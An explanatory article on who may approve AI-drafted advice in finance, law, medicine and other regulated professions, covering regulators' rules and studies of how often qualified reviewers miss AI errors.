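# Human review of AI-generated advice in regulated professions: who can approve it and when to suspend the system

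## Professional advice drafted by AI and the points where a human reviews it

In human review of AI-generated advice, a qualified person checks advice written by an AI system, before or after it reaches the client. Firms in finance, law, medicine, tax and audit depend on this check because a licensed person or firm has to answer for what the client receives, whatever software produced it. Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) cites a survey of financial firms in which 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages. He found that most retail firms had so far kept a person close to the decision. The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer can see and whether she can still change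 it.

### Regulated professions and personal advice

A regulated profession is an occupation that the law reserves, wholly or in part, to people or firms with a licence or registration. A regulator or professional body sets the entry standards and rules of conduct, and can take the licence away. Doctors hold their own registration. In UK finance, the FCA authorises the firm, and its Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for how the firm runs each area of its business. Tax advice is less strictly regulated, and in some countries an unqualified person may lawfully give it. The person who approves a letter therefore often shares responsibility for it, and sometimes someone else is mainly responsible.

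Most of the heavier duties apply to personal advice, which is a recommendation to a client that takes account of their circumstances, such as "take £20,000 out of your pension before April." General information, such as "withdrawals above the tax-free amount count as income," explains how something works and leaves the client to apply it. UK financial regulation makes roughly this distinction. Mills explains that a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances requires FCA authorisation, while guidance may narrow the options but not recommend one to the individual. In targeted support, a newer category between the two, an authorised firm makes a recommendation designed for a group of consumers with common characteristics.

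Chatbots make the line harder to hold, because a user who types in her salary, debts and age will tend to get a response based on them. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA has acknowledged this difficulty where language models rely on personalised context. The client's protection depends on which side of the line the response falls. About 26% of the UK adults in Mills's consumer survey trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

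AI-drafted advice is advice to a particular client that is written wholly or partly by an AI system and issued under a professional's or firm's licence. Automated advice reaches the client with no human directly involved in producing it, which is close to the definition in RG 255, a guide from the Australian regulator ASIC. The client may be unable to tell the two kinds apart. Automated advice is older than current AI systems, since online investment services were matching customers to portfolios by fixed rules long before language models could write a letter. Mills similarly distinguishes automation from autonomy: when a lender adds AI to a loan assessment that already ran without staff, no human role changes.

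Suitability is the central test for personal advice in finance. The advice has to fit the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and ability to bear loss. The same fund can suit a 35-year-old with a secure salary and be wrong for her father, who will need the money next year. A reviewer who knows little about the client therefore cannot apply the test, even with a thorough knowledge of the product.

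All five professions have a duty of care, which is the legal duty to act with the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession. It concerns how the professional worked more than the outcome, so a careful adviser whose recommendation loses money has not necessarily breached it. Regulators have mostly left such tests unchanged since AI arrived. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the FCA's long-standing position as being that it will not introduce AI-specific regulation. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply the existing framework.

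### One piece of advice, from first meeting to file check

Suppose a 61-year-old woman tells an adviser that she wants to invest £80,000 from the sale of a flat. Near the end of the meeting, she mentions that she will need £30,000 of it for building work in eighteen months. The firm's AI system transcribes the conversation and fills in the fact-find, the adviser's record of the client's circumstances, but leaves out the building work.

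At this stage, a reviewer can still correct anything easily. They remember the remark if they were in the meeting, and otherwise they can play the recording or call the client.

The system then drafts a recommendation to put the whole £80,000 into a fund that holds mostly shares and keep it there for at least five years. If the firm has stored the intermediate steps, a reviewer can see which products the system compared and which client facts it used, and can correct an input and generate a new draft. Without those records, she has little more than the finished letter. Mills treats this as a problem for regulated firms in general, since a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and it can't do that if nobody can reconstruct the basis for its advice, even when the advice is good.

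The next review takes place before the letter is released. The reviewer typically has the fact-find and the letter in front of her, and the two match. This is weak evidence that the letter is right, because it came from the fact-find and both omit the same £30,000. She can approve, amend or reject the letter, or escalate it to someone more senior, but she will find this error only by checking the recording or asking the client. She might do so if she notices that a woman of 61 with cash from a property sale has no spending plans.

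After sending the letter, the firm can still withdraw and correct it until the client acts. Once the client has bought the fund, the reviewer cannot undo the purchase. The reviewer can recommend selling at that day's market price, and the firm can compensate the client for a loss. How long an error remains correctable varies by profession. A tax adviser can often amend a return for some time after filing it. A lawyer can correct a court document, but the judge may remember the first version. In medicine, an error may be impossible to reverse once the patient has swallowed the wrong drug.

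A reviewer who checks the file six months later can see what the client did with the advice, whether she complained and how the investment moved, none of which was known before release. He can also compare this file with others. If ten fact-finds omit plans that clients mentioned late in the meeting, he can spot a pattern that someone reviewing one letter at a time would probably miss. By then he can do less for this client than the first reviewer could, but his findings can do more to improve the advice that later clients receive.

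### Forms of review

Firms choose when to review AI-drafted advice and how much of it to review. Reviewing every item before release gives the reviewer a chance to stop each error before it does harm. It is also the most expensive form of review, and the volume of work can make the review less effective. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on what the model produced. The last of these is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking.

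In a review of exceptions, a person checks only the drafts that a rule or the AI system has flagged, such as those that involve large sums, clients over a certain age or low confidence reported by the system. This saves most of the labour, but it means that the flagging rule determines which files a person reviews. In the £80,000 case, a rule that checks for short-term spending needs would have found none, because the fact-find recorded none.

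After-release review covers some or all of the advice that has already reached the client. Sample review covers a selection of advice, chosen at random or by risk, before or after release. A random sample lets the firm estimate how often its advice is wrong. A sample weighted towards risky cases tends to contain more errors per file, but its raw error rate will overstate the rate for advice as a whole.

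Mills expects firms to choose by risk, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls where an action is high in value or matters to the customer's outcome. Reversibility is the more useful test for deciding where to put reviewers. A small mistake that nobody can undo may deserve a check before release, while a larger one that the firm can fix the same day may not. Mills also wants firms to specify what the person reviewing should do, what information she receives, when she can intervene, how she records a challenge and how escalation works. He does not accept "a person in the loop" as a description of the arrangement. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the review, concludes that human review works only where reviewers have the right information and can interrogate the output.

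### The five roles in the Mills Review

Mills describes the human's position using a scale of five roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025). The AI system does more at each step, and the human moves from performing tasks towards setting limits and watching results. The table gives Mills's example of each role and the judgement that remains for a reviewer.

| Role of the human | Who does what | Example | What remains to judge |
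|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | An adviser has AI summarise a fact-find or draft a suitability letter | Does the text match the facts and the adviser's own recommendation? |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and work together | An analyst and an AI system develop an investment thesis | Which of the shared assumptions hold? |
| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends | AI searches the whole market; the adviser directs it and signs off | Is this the right option, and what did the system leave out? |
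| Approver | AI prepares an action and the human authorises it | AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report; an analyst approves the filing | Does the evidence justify letting this take effect? |
| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits and the human monitors | A money-management agent moves balances and pays bills | Are the limits right, and do the results stay inside them? |

The reviewer's task depends on how much she knows about the case. An operator has met the client and formed a view, so she compares the draft with what she already knows. By the consultant stage, the system has already done the comparison, and she has to reconstruct enough of its reasoning to be able to disagree with it. An approver may first learn of the case when she receives the request for authorisation. An observer doesn't see most cases and reviews the pattern of results afterwards.

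Mills is slightly inconsistent about the consultant role. He writes in his executive summary that the human decides, but in the chapter on the scale he writes that the human "gives guidance" while the AI leads. The difference is large for a licensed adviser, because deciding means adopting the recommendation as her own, and an adviser who has only answered a few questions about preferences may never have considered whether it was right. A firm that places its advisers at this level would do well to write down which of the two roles it means.

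The word "approver" can mislead as well. An adviser who signs an AI-drafted suitability letter approves it in the ordinary sense, yet Mills lists her as an operator because the AI system only helped with her task. In several of his examples, the human is the customer, who authorises each step when an AI agent switches her savings, or monitors the agent while it manages her balances. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers describes a similar choice between approving each transaction and letting an agent act within limits set in advance. The client's approval shows consent, but it cannot replace a professional's check on suitability, because clients who need advice generally cannot judge suitability themselves.

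Accountability gets harder to maintain along the same scale. Mills judges that the Senior Managers Regime works effectively for the first three roles, although at the consultant stage it may need real human challenge to the AI's output. Oversight becomes more difficult when the human is an approver, and when the human is an observer, a firm would struggle to show meaningful human control. This forecast is based on 140 written submissions and many meetings, not on cases in which the regime failed, and few firms have yet reached those later stages.

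The FCA returned to the subject on 24 November 2026 with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Agentic AI here means systems that take actions, such as moving money or arranging borrowing, as well as supplying information. According to Albu, the FCA holds the regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it. It expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. A company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and financial advice is among the activities that may require it. The people who chose the system and decided how much of its work a reviewer would see therefore remain responsible even after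 she approves the advice.

### Three separate questions

A firm has to decide whether the reviewer is competent to judge the advice, whether this piece of advice is sound, and whether the system should stay in use. Firms easily confuse these questions, which call for different evidence. Assessing the reviewer requires her qualifications and her record of catching errors, assessing the advice requires the client's facts, and assessing the system requires results from many clients.

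In the £80,000 example, the reviewer plays the recording, hears about the building work and rewrites the letter so that £30,000 stays in cash. She has done her job well, and the client receives sound advice. But the system may drop whatever clients say after the adviser's last scripted question, and her correction does not fix the 400 other fact-finds it may have prepared that quarter. Suppose instead that a passing lorry drowned out the remark, the system has an excellent record, and the reviewer approved the letter after glancing at the first page. The firm may have good reason to keep the system, but it still has to withdraw an unsuitable letter and retrain the reviewer. If the client had planned no building work, the letter would have been suitable and nobody would have noticed the inadequate review.

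## Who is qualified to approve AI-drafted advice

A reviewer of AI-drafted advice needs to know the profession well enough to recognise bad advice, and the AI system well enough to know where its drafts tend to go wrong. She also needs access to the client's facts and the authority to stop the advice from being sent. A licence is good evidence of professional knowledge but weak evidence that she meets the other requirements. In the £80,000 case, a planner with twenty years' experience would still need the recording or a call to the client to find out about the building work, and finding out would not help if a sales manager could release the letter over her objection.

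Most rules on review name one or two of these requirements and leave the firm to supply the others.

### The competence rules in RG 255

Australia's rules separate the requirements unusually clearly, although they predate language models that can draft a letter. ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), known as RG 255, deals with automated advice. A person who gives retail clients personal advice on most financial products must generally have a degree or equivalent, pass an exam and continue training, and must follow a code of ethics. New entrants also complete a professional year. These standards apply to human advisers, so on a literal reading nobody at a firm that gave only automated advice would have had to meet them.

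ASIC closed this gap by requiring each firm to have at least one "responsible manager" who meets the advisers' standards. A responsible manager is someone the firm nominates as directly responsible for significant day-to-day decisions about its services. ASIC thought that most existing firms already had someone suitable, except those whose managers had qualified on ten years' experience alone. It gave firms six months to comply.

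A firm with fifty human advisers needs fifty people who meet the standard for advisers, but a firm whose software advises fifty thousand clients could in principle need only one, a manager who does not have to read any of the advice.

ASIC wants firms to have people who understand the technology and algorithms, and people who can review the advice. The two groups need not overlap, and a small firm may have one person in each. How many a larger firm needs depends on its size and complexity. ASIC says a "suitably qualified" person should review a sample of the advice for compliance with the law, using judgement and looking for more information when the file doesn't contain enough. It warns against treating this as a box-ticking exercise, but it does not define "suitably qualified". The obvious benchmark is the standard advisers themselves must meet, since a reviewer who could not lawfully have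 given the advice is poorly placed to judge it.

One of the examples in ASIC's guide comes closer to AI-drafted advice. A client enters her details into an online tool for advice on her superannuation, the Australian form of workplace pension. The tool passes her to a human adviser because her circumstances are too complicated for it. The adviser can see everything she typed, but before relying on it he checks it with her and looks for gaps and inconsistencies. He is personally responsible for the advice he then gives, so he has to meet the professional standards himself.

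### Understanding the system without reading its code

ASIC expects someone at each firm to understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind its algorithm, but does not expect every firm to understand the computer code. For an investment tool, the rationale might be that money a client can leave alone for five years can go into shares. A rule might keep in cash any sum the client will need within two years. One risk is that the tool never asks about spending plans and so cannot apply that rule. Knowing these things lets a person predict which clients the tool will serve badly. A programmer who has read all the code may still be unable to do this, because judging whether two years is the right cut-off requires knowledge of investing.

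Another reason is that many firms buy their systems. In another of the guide's examples, a firm pays Company A to build its advice platform. Company A needs no licence because the firm advises the clients. The firm has to monitor the algorithm and understand its rationale, risks and rules, even if only Company A can read the code.

ASIC had rule-based software in mind, and asked firms to document decision trees where they were relevant. That approach suits language models less well. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set during training, and no line of code specifies when it will leave out a client's remark. A reviewer would learn even less from reading the code than in 2016, and she no longer has rules to look up. Instead, the firm can give her the instructions it wrote for the model, a list of the documents the model can draw on, and the errors found in testing.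 In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association similarly said that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tool can and can't do, but don't have to become experts in the technology.

Fidelity's *AI in financial advice and FCA expectations*, an investment platform's note for financial advisers, says they must be able to explain why a tool produced a recommendation. Asking the model is a poor way to find out, because a language model will give a fluent explanation on request that may not describe how it arrived at the draft. The reviewer does better to work out the case for the recommendation herself, from the client's facts and the product's terms, and see whether she reaches the same conclusion.

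Even this modest standard may be beyond many firms. Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* summarises a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which found that most firms already used AI and many only partly understood how it worked. The survey covered every use of AI in finance, so it is at best indirect evidence about people who review advice. Part of the difficulty is that firms depend on suppliers, which the FCA sees as a risk, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. A supplier can explain how it tested its product in general, but it cannot know that this firm's advisers leave spending plans to the end of the meeting.

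### The FCA's examples of October 2026

The FCA requires firms to employ people with the skills their jobs demand, and people who advise retail clients on investments must hold an approved qualification. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, supplements these rules with examples from the regulator's supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry and its AI Lab, which runs schemes such as AI Live Testing.

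In an analysis that LawFuel published, the law firm Latham & Watkins groups the guidance under three headings: the Consumer Duty and the treatment of vulnerable customers; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. The Consumer Duty is the FCA's requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The reviewer's competence matters most for governance and accountability, because a firm that relies on a human check must be able to show that the reviewer could have challenged the system.

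Early in 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. According to LawFuel, firms had found it hard to work out how the existing rules applied to new and untested uses of AI.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The complaint has some force for senior managers. The FCA can take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area, and an example of good practice does not show the minimum that would count as reasonable. She may need to know that minimum fairly soon. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that enforcement may follow failings the FCA has detected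 at more than 200 firms. That figure shows how widespread the failings are, but not how many of them involved a weak reviewer.

Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready with evidence. *AI in asset management*, the accountancy firm Buzzacott's reading of the FCA's expectations, suggests that the evidence might cover clear ownership of each process, procedures for escalating and overriding, and proof that staff can understand and challenge what the system produces. A firm could take much of this from its review log, if the log records how often each reviewer changed or refused a draft, why, and whether anyone released the advice anyway. But a firm can't tell from the number of refusals alone whether a reviewer who refused nothing all year was working with an excellent system or had learned that refusing gets her into trouble.

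### The EU AI Act and the Hong Kong circular

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Article 14 requires the company that builds the system to design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The two duties depend on each other, because the ability to stop a system is of little use to a junior employee who would be disciplined for using it.

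The Act does not specify any licence or qualification. The necessary competence will vary with the system, and national rules on who may practise law or medicine also apply.

Most AI-drafted advice falls outside these provisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses omits investment recommendations, tax advice, contract advice to a private client and audit opinions. In finance, the list covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for an individual's life or health insurance. In law, it covers systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law, so the same research tool could be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a solicitor does. Medical AI is mostly classified under a separate rule, which makes software high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an independent assessment before sale.

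The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A lender does not yet have to follow Article 26(2), but can already use the article as a job description for its reviewers.

In a November 2024 circular, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission classed the use of language models to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to clients as high-risk. Firms that use them this way should have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The Commission also expects suitably qualified and experienced people to oversee the model throughout its life.

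A check for factual accuracy is narrower than a check for suitability. Every statement about the fund's charges, past returns and other features in the £80,000 letter could be true, and the letter would still be unsuitable. Hong Kong firms have a separate duty to make suitable recommendations, so the circular does not excuse such a letter. But a firm that based its reviewers' instructions on the circular alone would omit the suitability check, which is the more important half of the job.

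### Laws that reserve approval to a licensed clinician

Several US states have taken a simpler approach and named the profession that must approve the advice. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI systems from conducting therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

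Under a comparable 2025 Texas law, a health practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must act within the scope of her licence and review the records that the AI creates. California's law, in force since January 2025, concerns health insurers. Only a physician or another licensed professional may refuse cover because treatment is not medically necessary, and she must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the case.

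These laws are easy to apply, since anyone can look up a licence. They also give the reviewer power, because in Illinois the plan has no standing without her approval. But they don't require her to understand the system. A psychologist who doesn't know that language models invent references satisfies the Illinois rule as fully as one who has spent a month testing the tool. Her licence also doesn't guarantee that she has met the patient. In ordinary therapy she will have, but an online service could employ a licensed psychologist to approve two hundred plans a day for people she has never spoken to. Her being licensed wouldn't settle whether a glance at each plan counts as "review".

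### Responsible charge in engineering

Engineers have argued for decades about what a professional's signature should mean on work that someone else produced. US states generally allow an engineer to seal a design only if she was in "responsible charge" of it, meaning she directly controlled and personally supervised the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who only reviews drawings after they are finished was not in responsible charge, however carefully she reviews them.

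Its ethics board applied the idea to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used AI-assisted software to prepare design documents and gave them only a high-level review. The client then noticed misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object in principle to the software, but it faulted the engineer for insufficient checking and for failing to keep responsible charge of the design.

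If finance or law adopted this standard, an adviser who met the client, chose the strategy and had AI write it up could sign the letter, but a reviewer who first saw the case as a finished draft could not. On Mills's five-role scale, the standard would accept the operator but usually not the approver. It would rule out much of the review that firms now plan, and they would lose a large part of the labour savings they hope for.

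The argument for the stricter standard is that advice, like an engineering design, depends on choices that do not appear in the final document, such as the loads an engineer assumed. But the standard may be too strict for routine letters, because a firm may send thousands of them and can correct them the next day, whereas bridges are expensive, few and hard to correct. A sensible compromise is to keep responsible charge for advice that the client cannot reverse. For other advice, the firm could let a later reviewer sign if she has the recording or can reach the client, since either would give her most of the information she missed by not being there.

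### What AI companies require of their customers

The companies that supply the models also have rules on professional review. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". For consumer-facing uses in fields that include law, healthcare, insurance and finance, Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional in the field to review advice before it goes out, and requires Anthropic's customer to disclose the use of AI.

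Anthropic's wording is the stricter of the two. It requires each piece of advice to be reviewed before release, whereas "involvement" could mean that a lawyer helped to design the service. Both are terms of the supplier's contract with its customer. A supplier can close an account, but it will rarely know whether anyone at the firm read the advice, and a client who lost money would normally rely on the firm's professional duties instead. These policies matter most where the law sets few requirements. In a country where anyone may sell tax advice, the supplier's terms could be the only written rule that requires a qualified reviewer.

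The table compares the rules that describe a reviewer in some detail.

| Rule | Knowledge of the profession | Understanding of the system | Client's facts | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG 255 (ASIC) | One manager at advisers' standard; "suitably qualified" file reviewer | At least one person, possibly someone else | File reviewer assesses all the information and may seek more | Not stated for the individual reviewer |
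| EU AI Act, article 26(2) | "Necessary competence"; no licence named | Covered by competence and training | Not stated | Required |
| Hong Kong circular | Suitably qualified and experienced people | Expected of those who oversee the model | Not stated; the check is for factual accuracy | Implied by review before release |
| Illinois therapy law | State licence | Not stated | Not stated | Plan needs the professional's approval |
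| Responsible charge | Licence and competence in the field | Not stated separately | Gained by taking part in the work | Direct control |
| Anthropic's policy | Qualified professional in the field | Not stated | Not stated | Implied by review before release |

The column on the client's facts has the fewest entries. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that professionals who approve advice know the client, which was reasonable when they had to write the advice themselves.

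### Whether a general licence is enough for specialist advice

Licences are broad. A doctor's registration covers every branch of medicine, and a lawyer who drafts wills may lawfully advise on a patent. Before AI, professionals' own limits helped keep them within their fields. A family lawyer asked about patents would have struggled to write the advice and would probably have referred the client to someone else. Now AI can give her a competent-looking draft in a minute, and she may feel able to approve advice she could not have written herself.

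The best argument for letting any licensed professional approve AI-drafted advice comes from lawyers' ethics rules. The American Bar Association's commentary on its competence rule allows a lawyer to take on an unfamiliar kind of problem without special training. She can become competent through the necessary study or by working with a lawyer who already is. Requiring a specialist for everything would raise prices and leave some clients without advice, particularly outside large cities. Much AI-drafted advice is also routine enough for any competent member of the profession to judge.

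A family lawyer who studies patent law only by reading the AI's draft, or by asking the same system more questions, has no independent standard to judge the draft by. She can check that it is coherent and that the cases it cites exist, but she is much less likely to notice if it omits an argument a patent lawyer would have made.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, regulators have often required more than the general licence. The clearest UK example is advice on transferring out of a defined benefit pension, which promises an income for life. A client who gives one up can seldom get it back. The FCA requires a pension transfer specialist, who holds an additional qualification, to give or check the advice. Under the FCA's guidance, a specialist who checks a colleague's advice should check all of it, confirm that the recommendation suits the client, and agree to it in writing before the client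 receives the report. A firm can use almost the same procedure for advice drafted by AI.

California's requirement of competence in the specific clinical issues follows the same principle, as does the engineers' code of ethics, which forbids engineers from signing documents on subjects in which they lack competence. ASIC is more flexible. It sets lighter qualifications for advisers on simple products, such as basic bank accounts and general insurance, and it requires the responsible managers to have knowledge of every product between them, not individually.

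Reviewers should have at least a general licence, but that should be enough only for approving advice they could have written without the system. They should pass other drafts to a specialist. The firm can make this easier by routing drafts by subject before review, because people who don't know a field are less likely to notice when a draft gives advice on it. For example, a letter about investing the proceeds from selling a flat may include a sentence suggesting that the client also move an old workplace pension, and that sentence needs a different reviewer from the rest.

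### One reviewer or a team

Few people have both an adviser's qualifications and a good understanding of language models, so a firm that required both of every reviewer would struggle to recruit. ASIC solves this by letting different people hold the skills. This also avoids repeated work, since one person can test a system and learn its faults on behalf of forty reviewers.

Each person may rely on the other for a check that neither is doing. Suppose the technologist at the firm in the £80,000 case knows that the transcription tool loses remarks made late in a meeting. He considers this a minor fault because he assumes the adviser will spot anything important. The adviser knows how much a spending plan matters, but has no reason to doubt the transcript. Together they know enough to catch the error, but the letter still goes out. Splitting the skills works only if the technologist's findings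 reach the reviewer in a form she can use, such as a note on the draft to check the last ten minutes of the recording for spending plans. She also has to tell him about the errors she finds, or he'll keep thinking the fault is minor.

Under the engineers' code of ethics, one engineer may coordinate a project and sign for the whole of it, provided that the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part sign their own. A firm could likewise have a tax specialist approve the tax section of a letter and a pension specialist the pension section. Somebody still has to judge the letter as a whole, because the advice can be unsuitable even if each section is sound. For example, putting the full £80,000 into a five-year plan might be best for tax but leave the client unable to pay her builder.

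The client's facts and the authority to refuse are much harder to divide between people. If a colleague holds the facts and the reviewer sees only a summary, her approval is no more reliable than the summary. If she can object but only her manager can stop the letter, the manager is the one approving it, and the firm should examine his qualifications and knowledge of the client. ASIC's responsible manager and the UK's senior manager are both accountable for how the firm gives advice, but holding either title doesn't make someone the reviewer of a particular letter. For each piece of advice, the firm should be able to name one person who had the client's facts, had the relevant professional knowledge or a specialist's written agreement, knew the system's recorded faults, and could have refused approval.

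## How often qualified reviewers miss errors

A reviewer with the right licence, the client's facts and the power to refuse can still approve a wrong draft. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving professionals AI output that contains errors and counting how many they catch. The results vary widely. Doctors in a 2025 simulation missed about two-thirds of the wrong drafts, while law students in a 2026 study caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes.

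### Doctors checking messages and diagnoses

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained a serious error. One misspelt the name of a drug and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth told a parent about stomach viruses when the child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

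The doctors missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four, and five noticed the diabetic child. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each wrong draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each wrong draft and left the error in. A firm that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

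Biro's team did not ask a second group of doctors to write replies without the drafts. Those doctors might also have missed the ketoacidosis, so the simulation cannot show whether the drafts made the replies more dangerous.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

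Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of the doctors used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were correct, so the average gap probably understates the harm when the advice was wrong.

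This trial compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did test this. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below its starting level.

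In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a medical AI system made on its own. The system, g-AMIE, is built on the Gemini 2.0 Flash model. It interviews a patient by text without giving advice, then drafts a clinical note and a message containing a diagnosis and a plan. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Twenty doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the drafts alongside the interview transcripts. They also reviewed notes by junior doctors and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who or what had written each one.

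The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after the edits and found that the reviewers had improved four of the 60 and made 13 worse. The reviewers improved the diagnosis more often when human colleagues had written the notes, in 20% of the junior doctors' cases and about 17% of the other colleagues' cases.

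One reason is that g-AMIE left less to improve. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, against 53.3% for the junior doctors and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants. The reviewers also reliably corrected details that the system had invented, which they could check against the transcript. Many of their other edits shortened the notes, and some of the 13 diagnoses that got worse may have lost something useful that way. Vedadi and colleagues doubt that scoring methods designed for doctors' notes work as well on longer AI-written ones. Even so, the result suggests that a senior doctor's edits are not always improvements.

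### Law students, lawyers and auditors

A court grants a default judgment when the person being sued never responds. The main trial court in Los Angeles has staff check as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, all for debts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each case against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on, which the user can open in the original filing.

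Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, half of them with the assistant and half without. The errors in the filings and in the assistant's recommendations occurred naturally. Averaged across requirements, the aided students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and worked about 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The table shows how often each group rejected cases with a defect.

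| What the defect should have done | Defective cases | Caught by unaided students | Caught by aided students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Required an amended claim | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The gain in the first row comes from a single case. Both groups did much better than the court, which had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have blocked judgment. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes.

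The difference between these students and Biro's doctors probably comes from their tasks and has little to do with law and medicine. The students had to check specific points, such as whether the filing gave the date of the last payment, and could open the page that was supposed to contain it, while the doctors had to decide whether a whole reply was safe. Nothing in a paragraph about stomach viruses pointed the doctors to diabetes.

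Longer legal writing is harder to check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but all failed the written judgment. Newer models might well pass. Still, a model that states the law accurately but reasons poorly is a hazard for an inexperienced lawyer, who may take the accuracy as a sign that the reasoning is sound. Having another model mark the judgments did not replace an experienced reader, because its marks often differed from the examining committee's.

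Auditors may make the opposite mistake and give AI evidence too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford et al., 2022), auditors who received evidence contradicting a client's estimate proposed smaller corrections when it came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The experiment predates the widespread use of language models and tested how auditors respond to evidence, not how they review drafts, so it gives no detection rate for AI-drafted advice. A financial advice firm that used any of the figures above would be extrapolating from another profession, and would do better to test its own reviewers.

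### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who sees a draft first has a different task from someone who writes the reply from scratch. A doctor who has only the parent's message asks what could be wrong with the child. If she also has a draft, she is more likely to ask whether it looks right, and a reply about stomach viruses is plausible for a child who is vomiting. Once she has that explanation, she tends to notice the symptoms that fit it.

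Qualified reviewers were missing machine errors long before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of machines that interpret heart traces. When the machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

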